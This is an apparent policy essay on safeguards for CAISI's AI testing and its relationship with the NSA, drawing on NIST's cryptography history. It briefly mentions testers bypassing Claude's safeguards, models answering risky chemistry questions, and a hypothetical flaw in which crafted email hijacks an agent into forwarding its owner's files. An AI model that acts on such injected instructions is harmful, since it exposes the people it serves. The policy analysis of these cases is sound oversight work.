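NIST's 2016 rules contain several safeguards that an AI institute could use, but the rules cover only cryptographic standards. CAISI already follows some of the same practices, though no statute requires it to. Congress has paid more attention to the center's budget and legal status than to its dealings with the NSA. The most detailed legislative text is Obernolte's House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Some of the safeguards below have not been proposed by anyone in the debate about AI, so their likely effects and costs are inferred from cryptography.

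### A public record of what other agencies ask for

CAISI could accept requests about its tests only in writing and publish them, with a short summary in place of anything classified. Rivest and Bernstein wanted much the same from NIST in 2014. From such a record, cryptographers would have learned in the 1970s that the NSA wanted a 48-bit key for DES, and in 2006 that it refused to explain the point *Q*. The record would have changed little about Clipper, because everyone could see what the government wanted. It would also have left out the NSA's contract with RSA Security, which bypassed NIST.

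CAISI keeps no such public record. Obernolte's bill would require its director to consult the Defense Department and members of the intelligence community, and the commerce secretary would send Congress "information relating to the consultation" once a year. A list of meetings might be enough to comply, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the information.

The record should cover the White House as well as the NSA. The instruction that affected CAISI most in 2026 was reportedly the one to stop publishing, and the public knows about it only through unnamed officials. The paperwork would take little effort. The greater risk is that officials would telephone instead of writing, or that the NSA would offer less help. Publishing a request could also reveal to a foreign spy service what worries American testers, though waiting some months to publish would reduce that problem.

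### Naming the agency that designed a test

Naming the NSA as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have brought stronger objections in 2006. But naming the designer is not enough by itself, since NIST approved Clipper's cipher even though it was publicly known that the NSA had designed it.

The center already names the designers of its unclassified work. It put all three agencies' names on the October guidance about AI incidents, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that members of a NIST consortium gave feedback. The same month, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered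 even when they recognized a question as risky. Because Scale's name is on the test, readers can take into account that the company also sells training data to AI developers.

The public knows only that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for the classified cyber tests. The three agencies could tell each developer which of them wrote each test. This would have almost no downside, although it might hint at what each agency is good at.

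### Enough experts to reject advice

More cryptographers would probably have saved NIST from Dual_EC_DRBG. They would not have changed the signature dispute, in which Kammer overruled NIST's own staff.

Obernolte's bill would double CAISI's budget and allow up to 15 expert hires outside the usual civil service rules, with pay up to the vice president's salary. Fifteen is almost four times the number of people NIST had working on cryptography when it approved the generator, but the new hires would have to cover hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and foreign models.

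The administration has not opposed a larger budget in principle. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers in January 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources. Obernolte's larger House draft with Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop.

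Even with more money, CAISI's experts would need access to the NSA's material to judge a classified test, and the NSA can limit that access. They could also leave for much better pay at the companies whose models they test.

### A duty to answer outside critics

If NIST had been required to answer Gjøsteen's criticism in 2006, it would have had to defend the bias in Dual_EC_DRBG's output. A duty to answer critics would have done less for DES, because NIST's officials did answer them at the 1976 workshop and still kept the short key.

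CAISI has no such duty. Obernolte's bill would require it to consult AI developers before it publishes guidelines, but not academics, customers or foreign governments. Developers are likely to object to tests that are too hard but not to tests that are too easy, so CAISI also needs to hear from people whom a lenient test would harm.

Answering every critic of every model report would take a small staff too much time, and the model might be obsolete before they finished. CAISI could instead take comments on its methods once a year. For its report on DeepSeek V4, a useful reply to critics would have been a second table that weighted the nine benchmarks differently.

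### Asking whether someone could corrupt a test

If NIST had asked whether anyone could corrupt Dual_EC_DRBG, rather than only whether anyone had, it would have replaced *Q*, though doing so would have annoyed one vendor and the NSA. Asking that question would not have helped with the DES key, whose weakness was already public.

In AI testing, somebody nearly always has to choose the questions, the threshold and the weights, so CAISI would need a routine for limiting the damage those choices could do. For example, it could have people from different agencies write questions separately, and keep a list of what they left out and why.

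CAISI could also make its choices easier to check. Before testing a model, it would put its questions and weights in a file, add random filler so that nobody could guess the contents from the file's hash, and publish that hash, a short fingerprint of the file. When CAISI later retired the test and released the file, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the file had not changed. This would have let outsiders check CAISI's statement that it chose the DeepSeek benchmarks before it saw the results. The hash would not reveal a question that someone had left out from the start.

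In their October guidance, the agencies already advise developers to attack their own controls and monitoring before relying on them. No public document applies the same advice to the government's own tests.

### An appeal that the Defense Department does not dominate

The 1989 memorandum often let the NSA win a dispute by waiting. A fairer procedure would set a deadline after which the civilian agency could go ahead, and it would need decision-makers from outside the security agencies. The federal board that decides whether to disclose software flaws is a possible model, since civilian departments have seats on it.

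Even a fair procedure for resolving disputes would not have helped with Dual_EC_DRBG, because NIST never formally disagreed with the NSA about it. In the signature dispute, such a procedure would have worked only if NIST's staff could have appealed to someone above Kammer.

Trump's order gives CAISI no way to contest the NSA director's threshold. Obernolte's bill would entitle CAISI's director to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. That would make it harder to leave CAISI out, but its director would have no vote. Appeals also take time, and in 2026 they would have gone to a White House that was a party to the dispute. A civilian panel might also underestimate a risk and release something dangerous.

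### A legal right to publish

NIST was free to publish what it knew about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, so a right to publish would not have helped there. It might have helped in the signature dispute by letting NIST's staff publish their own analysis of RSA. The case for this safeguard comes mainly from CAISI's short history. According to Brookings, the center published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The report on Claude disclosed that testers had bypassed its safeguards with publicly known methods. Such reports had stopped by late 2026.

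Under Obernolte's bill, the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and in April 2026 the White House forced one out within days. A director who wanted to keep the job could decide that publication was not appropriate. A safer bill would require an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, or a written explanation to Congress.

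The bill would also bar CAISI from publishing anything a developer had supplied unless the developer agreed. Companies might stop volunteering their models without such a rule, but the rule could also let them block the release of embarrassing details. CAISI would need to keep its own findings separate from the companies' documents.

Some information could reach the public through the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would still apply. The original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

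### A wall between testers and interceptors

A wall between the NSA staff who test a model and their colleagues in signals intelligence would stop the testers from sharing what they found, except through the official process for software flaws. Such a wall would have kept signals intelligence staff out of the joint NIST-NSA working group after 1989 and given NIST a counterpart with a stake in strong encryption.

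The wall might not have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG. If Green is right about a small group inside the NSA, the staff who dealt with NIST passed on the flaw without knowing about it. The wall would have to block instructions from such a group too. But testers need their colleagues' knowledge of how real attacks work, which is the main reason to involve the NSA. A rule that allowed general techniques through but blocked requests about particular tests would be hard to write and even harder to enforce.

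Nobody has published a rule on what the NSA's testers may tell the rest of the agency. The agencies also ask developers to report incidents and near misses directly to both CAISI and the NSA's center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Sending the reports only to CAISI would be an easy first step toward separating the testers from the rest of the NSA. Full separation would be harder, because the NSA would need separate experts for testing and for Rudd's task force. Outsiders could not see whether the separation worked, but an inspector general could check. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary of a Senate bill, includes audits by an inspector general and by Congress's own auditors, but the bill concerns NIST rather than the NSA.

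### Outside evaluators and foreign guests

Outsiders found both flaws in Dual_EC_DRBG but could not make NIST listen, so this safeguard depends on the duty to answer critics.

Liu's plan for third-party assessors is the most developed proposal for classified AI tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reprints it with five steps:

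1. The agencies named in Trump's order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a federally funded research center, which gets access directly from the developer.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It sends a classified report rating the model "exceeds threshold," "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold" on each standard.
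5. The NSA director decides.

Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the low first-year figure is more than Obernolte's bill would authorize for all of CAISI. She proposes a one-year pilot as a cheaper start.

If the director overruled the assessors, the plan would leave a written record that a critic inside the government or on an intelligence committee could use. But agencies that run the program sponsor all four of the research centers she names. One of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, does research for the NSA. Such a center might well have caught an accidental flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, but it is much less likely to have exposed a deliberate one.

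Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. Liu's research centers already have cleared staff, so Gottheimer's objection applies more to private firms. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have had CAISI certify private auditors and required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those auditors would have checked the companies, not the government's tests.

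Foreign guest researchers would provide a different kind of check. NIST's cryptographers host several a year, and a Belgian or Korean researcher who has worked there can tell colleagues at home how NIST makes decisions. Obernolte's bill would allow staff exchanges with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries. Guests would cost little but could not see classified tests, so they would help most if CAISI resumed its unclassified tests.

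### Published criteria for trusted partners

Liu also wants NIST to take public comments and then publish criteria for which organizations get early access to a powerful model. Eligibility would depend on what an organization does, so a small water company could qualify if its work was critical enough. NIST similarly took comments on its criteria for AES.

Her example of what to avoid is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without clear rules for joining. Large technology and security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, dominated its first group of members. CISA's own advisers later asked it to clarify the requirements. Published criteria would take little effort to write and would not reveal any secret test. They would have made no difference to Dual_EC_DRBG, because nobody needed permission to use it.

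### One flaw under three arrangements

Suppose government testers run a classified test on an AI agent that thousands of organizations use to handle email. They find that a certain kind of message makes the agent forward its owner's files to the sender. Two competitors' agents have the same flaw, and each company could fix it in about a month. Suppose also that, if CAISI is in charge, it tells the companies within a week and publishes a summary after 90 days, a common deadline among researchers who report software flaws.

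| Who learns of the flaw | Agencies kept apart | Cooperation on the record | NSA lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Day 1, from its own test | Day 1, from a joint test | Perhaps never |
| NSA | When CAISI reports it to other agencies | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| The developer | Within a week | Within a week, unless CAISI agrees to a delay | When the agencies think it appropriate |
| The two competitors | Within a week | Within a week, unless CAISI agrees to a delay | Perhaps never |
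| A foreign ministry that uses the agent | By day 90 | By day 90, with a note of any delay and who asked for it | Perhaps never |

Keeping the agencies apart gets word of the flaw to the companies fastest, but only if CAISI finds it. CAISI probably would find this one, since it has tested agents for hijacking before, but it might miss a flaw that only an experienced intruder would think to look for. The NSA could also become involved again if the charter of the procedure for software flaws covers this one. CAISI would then have to submit the flaw to a secretariat that the NSA runs, and the companies might have to wait while the agencies discussed it. To keep the agencies fully separate, Congress would need to exempt CAISI's findings from the procedure.

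With cooperation on the record, the NSA could ask CAISI for time to use the flaw against the ministry. CAISI could refuse. If it agreed, the ministry would learn from the published note that an American agency had wanted a delay, and would search its old email for attacks. That would give the NSA a good reason not to ask. The NSA could still find a similar flaw in its own test and say nothing.

An NSA lead gives the testers the best chance of finding the flaw. The agency would probably report it, because American departments use the same agent and government policy favors disclosure. But outsiders could not know when the agency reported the flaw or whether the competitors had also heard. Trump's order does not require the agencies to send NIST the results.

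The bills in Congress would not clearly settle this case. Gottheimer's bill would require an NSA review before a model's release and after substantial changes, but this agent is already on sale. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, an unofficial summary, that means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The theft of government files would probably not qualify.
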